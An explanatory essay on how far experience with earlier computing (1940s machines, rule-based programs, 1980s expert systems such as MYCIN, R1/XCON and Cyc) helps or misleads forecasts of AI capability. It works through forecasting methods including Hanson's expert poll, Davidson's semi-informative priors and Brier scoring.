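# How well experience with past computing eras predicts AI capability progress

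## Three earlier eras of computing and the lessons people took from them

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on what the forecaster has already seen computers do. *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), by the economist Robin Hanson, is an unusually explicit example. Hanson had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, and had just presented a paper at a conference in his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. He guessed that in twenty years the specialty had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go.

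He had looked at real systems. The most impressive one at the conference wrote sentences describing simple videos, and human judges accepted 601 of its 2,247 sentences as true, about 27%. Over the next five years Hanson put his question to specialists in other subfields. Most said their subfield had come 10% or less of the way to human level, though two said that programs for solving constraint problems had reached it twenty years earlier. From 2014 on, some reported that progress had sped up. In 2016 Henry Kautz estimated that work on language had come 10% of the way, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five years. Hanson's estimate of a century assumes that the earlier pace continues, so faster progress would shorten it.

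Experience like Hanson's may improve forecasts of what AI can do, or it may make them too optimistic or too pessimistic. Most of the experience people draw on comes from three eras: the failure-prone machines of the 1940s, the rule-based automation that followed, and the expert systems of the 1980s. The eras overlap, and rule-based automation never ended.

### What the work was like

People who worked with early machines like the following two learned that long computations break down. ENIAC, the US Army's room-sized electronic calculator, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes, and the Army's *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* (1948) put the average run without some failure at only a few hours. Some tubes died outright, while others misbehaved once in a hundred or a thousand times, which was harder to notice, so the operators ran tests. A full test took an hour or more. For about half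 an hour of that, some four people set 3,600 switches and then set them back, which risked introducing new mistakes into the problem they had interrupted. In his lecture *Error Correcting Codes* (1995), the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that at Bell Labs in the late 1940s he got most of his computing done at weekends, on a machine that ran unattended. When it detected an error, it tried again up to three times, then dropped the problem and went on to the next. Two Mondays in a row, Hamming came in to find every problem dropped and no answers. His annoyance led him to invent codes that let a machine locate and correct its own errors.

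Rule-based automation is software that carries out a task by following steps a programmer has specified in advance. The daily work was writing those steps. Gilbert Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, told business readers that ordinary programs contained thousands of instructions, and that the programmer had to give the machine the "how" as well as the "what", in minute detail. A program could not sensibly handle a case the programmer had not foreseen. People usually summarize this as "Computers do only what they are told", an idea older than electronic computers. MacTutor's *Quotations Ada Lovelace* quotes Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage never finished: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

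IBM had its own reasons to like this lesson. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2010) treats the film comedy *Desk Set* as a public relations triumph for the company. In the film, a technician asks the office computer about "Curfew" instead of Corfu, the computer malfunctions, and someone fixes it with a bobby pin. The film could reassure audiences that computers were useful but unintelligent tools. So at least some of the people who held the lesson learned it from the cinema and had never written a program.

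An expert system is a program that makes decisions by applying if-then rules drawn from human specialists, usually through long interviews. Companies often wanted one because a specialist was about to leave. Douglas Lenat recalled an example in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers. He said the oil-services company Schlumberger built its Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted the tilt of rock layers around a borehole, largely because its best interpreter was retiring. Reid Smith added that the man's expertise was specific to the US Gulf Coast, and that it also applied in the Niger Delta but not in the reefs of western Canada.

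At the same meeting Herb Schorr described showing an expert system to IBM's top management committee. His team changed the rules live, and the executives liked it. He found out afterwards that the data-processing centre had thrown every other user off the computer for a few hours so that nothing could crash it, which would not happen for an ordinary customer. By 1984 people were expressing doubts publicly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at that year's main American AI conference. An audience member asked for examples of expert systems from the last five years that were succeeding in operation, and said, "I don't see any." John McDermott, who had built the best-known expert system, named several others but conceded that he did not know how much their owners used them. People concluded from years like these that AI works in demonstrations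 and then disappoints.

### How machine learning differs

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples or feedback instead of writing its rules by hand. In the most common form, the builder starts with a program full of adjustable numbers, runs it on an example, compares the output with the right answer, changes the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer, and then repeats the process many times. Often nobody can work out the finished program's rules by examining it.

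Training on labelled examples gets around an obstacle that stopped both programmers and expert-system builders, which is that people cannot state much of what they know. Burck quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT as saying that someone who recognises a pattern often has no idea what the classification rests on. A programmer cannot code a rule like that, and a specialist cannot dictate it in an interview, but either of them can label ten thousand pictures. The contrast with the 1940s is that a trained program makes mistakes even when the hardware works perfectly, because its fit to the examples is imperfect. Replacing a part will not fix those mistakes, but more or better training might.

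In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program with two learning routines, one for remembering past positions and how they turned out, the other for improving the way it evaluated positions. Before long it was beating him consistently. In a strict sense the program did only what Samuel told it to do, since he wrote both routines, but he had not told it how to play better than he could. This case is consistent with Lovelace's sentence, but it contradicts the inference people usually draw from that sentence, that a program cannot outdo its programmer at the task.

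Samuel drew a more conservative conclusion. He told Burck that the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine simulates. He had as much first-hand experience with a learning program as anyone alive, but he still described its limits in terms of rule-based programming.

### Too much too soon, too little too late

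Forecasts of AI progress have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck found him still standing by the prediction in 1964. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. That same year Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and the reporter then recalled Hut's remark in a *New York Times* article, which the *Deccan Herald* reprinted.

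Experience may not always push predictions in the same direction, but there is some reason to suspect that disappointment makes people more pessimistic. At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank of Yale recalled a colleague warning him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he thought he could do it in ten years, but at the panel he said he might not manage it in fifty. Pessimism about machines is older than AI's disappointments, though. ENIAC ran much longer between failures than sceptics had predicted, according to *J. Presper Eckert*, the University of Pennsylvania's profile of the machine's chief engineer.

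To judge whether a forecast was too high or too low, readers first need to know whether it was about capability or deployment. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score different systems. Deployment is how widely people use a system, and it also includes what the system earns. The two can diverge, and expert systems are the best example. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace what had happened to commercial systems listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were thriving. Forecasters had put the market at $4 billion, but it turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

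Gill concluded that many systems were short-lived because users did not accept them, developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed, not because the systems missed their technical or economic targets. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the expert-systems field, gave a similar account of Sperry at the Computer History Museum's meeting. Sperry spent about three years trying to sell specialised AI machines, and Feigenbaum thought its sales staff could not or would not learn to sell them.

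A person who saw expert systems disappear from offices and concluded that the programs could not do the work was using evidence about deployment to answer a question about capability. It would also be a mistake to infer that a method would work on other tasks because it met a narrow technical target, as many of Gill's systems apparently did.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to score these forecasts is by how many years they missed. Simon's date for chess was thirty years too early. Hut's hundred years was 81 years too late if it counts as a date, though that reading is harsh because he hedged with "may be" and "maybe even longer". Hanson's "at least a century" is a minimum, so it fails if human-level AI arrives before 2112, and the size of the miss would depend on the arrival date.

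Dates say nothing about confidence, so a better forecast states a probability. Suppose a forecaster looks at twenty statements of the form "an AI system will do this task by the end of next year" and gives each a 10% chance. Six come true. A common way to score this, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and squares it. Each of the six events costs 0.9² = 0.81, and each of the fourteen non-events costs 0.1² = 0.01. The average is

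(6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.25.

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% every time would score exactly 0.25. The forecaster was on the right side of 50% in fourteen of twenty forecasts but still scored no better than that. A forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

The example also shows poor calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and here they happened three times in ten. It takes many forecasts to show poor calibration, and even twenty may provide less evidence than they seem to, because they may not be independent. If a single unexpected advance made all six events possible, the forecaster's one mistake was counted six times.

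### When experience is to blame

A badly wrong forecast by someone who spent years working with expert systems does not show that those years caused the error. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and some questions are too hard for forecasters of any background. Hut, who was wrong about Go, was an astrophysicist, so his error is poor evidence that experience with weak programs misleads forecasters.

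A forecast can also fail because of how it extrapolates from experience. Hanson's estimate combined a judgement about past progress with an extrapolation, and the extrapolation could be wrong even if the judgement was sound. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes two ways this could happen. A few subfields might reach human level long before the rest and be enough, or subfields that turn out to be important might not exist yet. Researchers' estimates of past progress also disagree with the dates they give when asked directly for human-level AI, and the survey answers alone don't show why. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists several possible reasons, including that people use a different scale for each question, that they know of grounds to expect acceleration, and that the direct question is so hard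 that the answers mean nothing.

Better evidence would look like one of these, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- The forecaster names the older experience as the reason, as Hanson did. People's accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable, but this is at least a link.
- The same person's forecast changes after the experience. Schank's move from ten years to perhaps more than fifty is a case, although in that decade he had also learned more about the problems themselves, and that kind of experience ought to change a forecast.
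- On the same question in the same year, people with the experience err differently from otherwise similar people without it.
- An experimenter gives some people the experience and others not, at random, and then asks both groups for forecasts.

The same test applies to accurate forecasts. At the 1984 panel, Schank also predicted that large companies would be disappointed by what their new AI groups produced, and that their presidents would complain to senior defence officials. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Schank drew on twenty years in the field, and he was broadly right about money and deployment.

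## Theory: when past experience should carry over to a new technology

Schank's experience helped him predict how companies and funders would behave, but not how long his own research would take. Psychologists have an explanation for why experience helps with some predictions and not others.

### When experience makes judgement trustworthy

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that a professional's intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular, so that the same cues tend to come before the same outcomes, and the person must have long practice in it, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree but mostly did not. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements were wrong, while Klein had studied fire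 commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and needed no other.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. People can also feel sure of their judgments when neither the setting nor their experience justifies it. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

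People who forecast AI ten years ahead get very little feedback. In a forty-year career, a researcher could make and check only four such forecasts in sequence. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more on any subject. Many were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and most gave little or no indication of confidence. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still list a lack of forecasts whose outcomes are known among the field's main weaknesses.

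Whether AI progress is regular enough is harder to say. Kahneman and Klein considered long-range political forecasting close to hopeless, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. AI progress has more structure than long-range politics. Sarma and colleagues point to the growth of computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware, and to scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to how well it performs. Trend extrapolation, which forecasts by continuing a measured rate of change, depends on such regularities. But scaling laws describe machine learning, so nobody could have learned them by building expert systems, whose if-then rules came from interviews with specialists such as geologists.

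The lessons people learned in those years may have been accurate at the time. When programmers had to write out every step, a good way to guess whether a computer could do a task was to ask whether anyone could state the steps. That test became much less reliable once developers could train a program on examples. Someone who had relied on it for twenty years would have had little reason to drop it until their predictions started failing.

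Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only part of a job. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Someone who maintained an expert system could find out the same day whether a new rule had broken an old one, and within a year or two whether the customer had stopped using the program. Their hunches about bugs and customers therefore probably deserve respect, but the work gave them no practice at predicting which methods would exist in 2010. Kahneman was particularly concerned that good feedback on short-term tasks makes professionals overconfident about long-term ones.

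AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds that AI has several features of the subjects people predict badly, but guesses that AI forecasts are still fairly informative when taken together.

The two conditions apply to intuition, so a forecaster who can't rely on intuition may still be able to use a formula. Kahneman and Klein report that simple formulas often beat professionals where regularities are weak. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the advantage comes from treating the same evidence the same way every time. But building a formula requires a body of similar cases, and it keeps working only if conditions stay about the same. With AI, people disagree about which cases are similar.

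### Which cases are similar

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The reference-class problem is that every event belongs to many classes, usually with different base rates, and the historical record does not determine which class is right.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried several classes side by side. Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only two things each year, how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. What should that person believe by now?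 The answer depends on how likely success seemed in the first year, and Davidson looked for that number in four places:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, his conservative estimate was a chance of 1/300 in the first year, and his optimistic one was 1/50.
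- Technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been two of these in history, the chance should be below about 1/130.
- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Davidson assumed there were ten, and capped the chance at 1/100 so that his method would not predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. An unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year.

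The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least informative because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. The class he thought most relevant rests on his own list of 11 successes. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and said that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

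### What seventy years of failure are worth

Davidson's simplest model treats each calendar year as an attempt to build AGI. Every attempt has the same chance of success, but nobody knows that chance, so the forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. If the first guess is 1/k, then in the version Davidson mostly uses, n failures in a row lower the guess for the next year to 1/(k + n). Someone who starts at 1/100 will be at 1/200 after a century of failure. A forecaster whose first guess comes from many closely similar cases should lower it less. The model has a setting for this, and raising it from 1 to 10 means that the same century lowers the guess only to 1/110.

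To find the chance of success within the next m years, first work out the chance that all of them fail. Next year fails with probability (k + n − 1)/(k + n). If it does, the year after fails with probability (k + n)/(k + n + 1), and so on. Multiply these fractions together and each numerator cancels with an earlier or later denominator, which leaves

(k + n − 1) / (k + n + m − 1).

Subtract this from one, and the chance of at least one success is

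m / (n + k + m − 1).

For the ten years from 2026 to 2035, m = 10. Counting from 1956, when AI became a field with a workshop at Dartmouth College, there were 70 failed years by the end of 2025. If the first guess was one half (k = 2), the chance is 10/(70 + 2 + 10 − 1) = 10/81, or about 12%. If the first guess was 1/300 (k = 300), the chance is 10/379, or about 3%.

Someone could also start the count in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field began adopting that method. That leaves only 14 failures, and k = 2 gives 10/25, or 40%.

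| First-year chance | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% |

Starting the clock later discards old experience. Starting it in 2012 treats expert systems, and everything else before that year, as a different activity whose failures have no bearing on this one. This more than triples the forecast for someone whose first guess at the yearly chance of AGI was one half, but makes almost no difference for someone whose first guess was 1/300. The second person expected AGI to take centuries, so 70 years without it lower their yearly chance only to 1/370, while the first person's falls to 1/72. Whether the old failures still count therefore matters mainly to people who would have expected success fairly quickly.

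The 40% should not be taken seriously as a forecast. Setting k = 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Davidson points out that a person using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Starting the count in 2012 has the same problem, since the 40% assumes that AGI had an even chance of arriving during 2012.

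Davidson's forecasts covered the period from the end of 2020 to 2036, for which k = 2 gives 20% and k = 300 gives 4%. He also counted attempts by effort instead of calendar time. His central figure rose to 8% when each attempt was a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers had done, and to 15% when it was a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so that many attempts would occur within a few years. Combining the versions gave 8% overall, and other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

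This kind of arithmetic helps determine how far a record of failure should lower a forecast. Davidson concluded that a forecast below about 5% for AGI by 2036 would have to come mainly from believing, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures since 1956 are not enough to justify a forecast that low.

But someone still has to choose k and the starting year, and the calculation leaves out any evidence from the systems themselves. A year in which programs went from failing an exam to passing it counts as one failure, the same as a year in which nothing worked. Davidson acknowledged that this makes the forecasts for the next few years too high when existing systems are far from AGI. By the same logic, they could be too low when systems are close.

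A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, went further and called the model "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first attempt at AGI and so no sensible probability for it. Davidson partly answered complaints that the model is unrealistic by comparing it with models in which AGI requires several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. This suggests that the constant chance is a tolerable simplification, but it does not help anyone choose the first guess.

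### Hanson's poll

Robin Hanson's method depends on judging how much of the distance AI has already covered, a judgement that Davidson's model deliberately avoids. Between 2012 and 2017 Hanson put the question to about fifteen specialists, often after a talk or at a workshop. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can define a subfield in which there has been great progress.

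Melanie Mitchell said that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level in twenty years, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing.

Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries depends heavily on assuming a constant speed. If each twenty-year period instead covered twice the distance of the one before, answers of 5 to 10% would imply human level 48 to 66 years after 2012. The poll gives some reason to doubt a constant pace, since the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* shows four reports of acceleration and two of slowing down.

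According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to advance in large lumps, because academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field. But smooth progress can still speed up. Citations also measure a paper's influence on other researchers, which may be a poor guide to what programs can do.

Henry Kautz's 2016 answer of 10% for language allows a rough check. At a constant pace, the remaining 90% would take 180 years, until about 2196. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations on almost any subject. Language involves more than conversation, but this was far more progress than one would expect in six years at that pace. The constant-pace estimate leaves out the acceleration that Kautz had also noticed.

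Relying on the poll also means assuming that the specialists know what human level is. Kautz and Boi Faltings were the two who thought constraint programs, which find arrangements that obey a set of rules (a school timetable, for example), had reached it long ago. But Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, estimated in 2015 that her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind. If so, specialists in closely related work meant different things by "human level", and averaging their percentages makes little sense.

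Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest treating these percentages with caution. A researcher with twenty years in a subfield can probably judge what has changed in that time. It is harder to judge what fraction of the whole distance that change covers, because most of the people Hanson asked had never seen their subfield reach the end.

### Is AI like electricity?

People who argue that AI has been overhyped before use earlier AI booms as their reference class. A more recent essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead compares AI with electricity and the internet. They still consider AI a major technology, and in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described it as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution.

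The essay distinguishes three stages: inventing new methods, such as large language models; developing products that use them; and people and firms deciding to adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about adoption, but they also make some claims about capability. One is that benchmarks can overstate it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they think the score is poor evidence of whether it can practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to knowledge and too little to skills that are harder to test. They also reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could far surpass people in a short time. They do not predict that capability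 will stall, and the future they describe has AI far more advanced than in 2025.

According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan expects AGI to take longer than people think and to come only after extensive real-world use of AI. The comment is a second-hand report of an interview, but if this view is right, slow adoption would also slow progress in capability.

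Some critics accept much of the argument about adoption. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel supports the comparison with older technologies in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describing people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". His description is evidence about how people use current systems, but it doesn't settle what later systems will be able to do.

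The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, only better. Theahura suggests this could happen if developers pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings, and adds that if it does happen, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left for humans. That moves too quickly from capability to adoption. Firms still have to buy the systems and reorganise around them, and many of the expert systems that Gill traced fell into disuse even though they had met their technical targets. Experience with older computing is probably relevant to adoption, because managers and customers still decide whether to use a system, even though machine learning has replaced the methods of the 1980s.

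The comparison with electricity looks weakest where AI speeds up AI research, because electricity could not do the work of designing better power stations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding has changed at the company, which develops the Claude models. Staff wrote code themselves from 2021 to 2023, copied in short pieces from chatbots over the next two years, and then had agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in making them appear capable.

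Engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades, which is a partial precedent for recursive self-improvement. But there are no past cases of the full version, in which AI systems build their own successors, from which to calculate a base rate. This lack of precedent does not make it likely, but the record of electricity or the internet cannot show that it is unlikely.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take five years if the model that designed the drug gets smarter. This is a good reply to someone who expects the economy to change overnight, but it doesn't show that AI capabilities will grow slowly. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan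 said that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

So both sides have reason to watch how much AI research is done by AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up that research. They suggest that forecasters who expect long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The leading laboratories can best measure this, but competition gives them a reason to keep their figures private.

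## What expert systems taught, and which lessons held

The builders of expert systems described their problems in unusual detail. Their accounts let readers check which lessons depended on hand-written rules and which also apply to machine learning.

### How the programs worked

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules, each with conditions and an action. The program kept the facts of the current case in a working memory. A separate part, the inference engine, compared the rules with those facts and selected one to apply.

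Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive, and the program has to produce a complete system that will run. Three simplified rules might be:

- If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
- If a controller has no place yet and a suitable slot is free, put the controller in that slot.
- If a controller has no place yet and no suitable slot is free, add a box with more slots.

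The first rule applies straight away and adds a controller. That changes the facts, so the engine compares the rules with them again. If all the slots are full, the third rule adds a box. The second rule then applies and puts the controller in the new box. The engine stops when no rule applies. Nobody has to write this sequence in advance, which was much of the attraction.

In forward chaining, a program applies rules to known facts to reach conclusions. MYCIN, a medical program that Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection. It found the rules that could establish that conclusion and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

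MYCIN had about 500 rules and took some 20 person-years to build, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. In its best-known test, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing which ones came from the program. They judged MYCIN's treatments right 65% of the time, and those of the human specialists 42.5% to 62.5% of the time. MYCIN's lead over the best human was therefore two judgements out of eighty. This is good evidence that MYCIN matched specialists on this kind of case, but weak evidence that it was better.

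Hospitals did not adopt MYCIN. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes this to the time it took to enter a patient's data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical worries. But MYCIN's inference engine could run rules on any subject, so in 1977 a Stanford team removed the medical knowledge and used the empty "shell" to build other systems. Start-ups were soon selling shells to companies.

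### R1 at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial system was R1, later called XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers with so many options that most orders were unique, and its attempts to write a conventional program to configure them had failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott described how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built R1 out of rules.

McDermott's first version of R1 took three person-months, had about 250 rules, and could handle simple orders. Judging from its mistakes on harder ones, he guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed and that an adequate version would take four or five months. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then R1 had about 750 rules, because special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

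Digital then tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six experts spent hours checking the results and found 12 mistakes, only two of them at the level of detail people normally worked at. The experts were extremely impressed, and the company expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Instead, from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

McDermott divided the causes of the reports into five roughly equal groups. Two were not errors by R1: mistakes in the data people typed in, and confusion by the person reporting. The other three were wrong component descriptions, wrong rules and missing rules. On those figures, R1 itself made mistakes on about 24% of orders, no better than 12 mistakes in 50. Orders had become more complex in the meantime, and McDermott concluded that a test of 50 had covered only a tiny fraction of the orders R1 could receive.

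R1/XCon did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives its accuracy as 95 to 98% by 1986, after 80,000 orders. Estimates of the savings differ. *AI becomes an industry (1980–present)* (2020) gives $40 million a year by 1986, while Middlesex University and Time both give $25 million.

XCON took more work to maintain as it grew. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital started training its own maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. XCON had 2,500 rules by then. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly sixty a week. Digital designed a new rule language mainly to make the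 changes easier.

### What experts could not say, and what programs did not know

Experts can't state everything they know, and builders called the resulting delay the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Digital's experts could outline the job reliably, but they remembered many details only when looking at a particular configuration. So McDermott ran an order through R1, showed an expert the result and asked what was wrong with it. One mistake usually reminded the expert of several related cases, and each became a rule. For two parts of the job, the experts swore they had told him everything. He wrote those parts as ordinary code, but later had to replace it with rules because the experts had left things out.

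Sometimes the missing knowledge was about the workplace. R1 added any part that a customer had forgotten to order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this. About 20% of the orders the plant received were incomplete, and it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's plans for those orders were useless to the plant.

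The second problem was brittleness, meaning that systems worked well on the cases their rules covered but failed absurdly on others. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out in *Expert Systems* that systems built for a single task often contained no statement of where their knowledge ended. MYCIN, for instance, could try to prescribe penicillin for a broken window. A field could also change after its experts had been interviewed. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) thought, in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, that frequent and unpredictable changes in the law had limited the use of legal expert systems.

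### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought both problems arose because the programs had no common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge, such as the fact that people cannot be in two places at once, in a form a program could reason with. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1986) wrote in *CYC* that they were doing this by hand because decades of work had convinced them that the attractive alternatives, machine learning and programs that read text, would not scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge to start from.

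Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected it to know enough by the mid-1990s to learn mostly by reading. By 1995 his team had entered about a million statements and was still entering more. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the program ever became generally intelligent. Lenat's company, Cycorp, survived by building applications for paying customers.

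Cyc is one of the clearest cases of experience leading a forecast astray, because its founders cited their experience as the reason for the forecast. That experience made them too optimistic about entering knowledge by hand and too pessimistic about learning without it. Large language models later picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge by predicting the next word in ordinary text, without a hand-built knowledge base. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat argued that language models were untrustworthy and still needed the explicit, checkable reasoning that Cyc offered. That may be a good argument about reliability, but it doesn't support the claim that learning could not start without Cyc.

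### What people forecast during the boom

The most ambitious plan of the 1980s was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government announced in 1981. It was a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers that would run Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The project produced working parallel computers but ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals.

Most of the excitement in business was about much narrower programs. IBM's first expert system diagnosed faults in disk drives during final testing. Time reported that it cost about $100,000 and saved $12 million a year. Herb Schorr of IBM expected the company's total of 50 systems to double every year for the next few years, and Ed Mahler of Du Pont expected his company to go from 200 systems to 2,000 by 1990. These are forecasts of deployment, and someone could have believed all of them while thinking human-level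 AI was a century away.

Edward Feigenbaum said that every system he and his co-authors had looked at raised productivity more than tenfold. But they were collecting success stories for a book, *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), and most of the commercial systems that Gill traced had fallen into disuse by 1992. The book's reviewer in the Los Angeles Times, writing in October 1988, a year after the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, still saw "little doubt" that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked.

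Some people in the industry expected expert systems to disappoint. The market-research firm INPUT (1985) cited Ada Lovelace's remark that people first overrate a new development and then undervalue it. INPUT thought that database systems, the COBOL programming language and other supposed final answers had been through this cycle or were still in it. It was certain that expert systems would go through it too, but did not know how far along they were. INPUT's forecast, based on older software, was good, but without a date it would have been little help to an investor.

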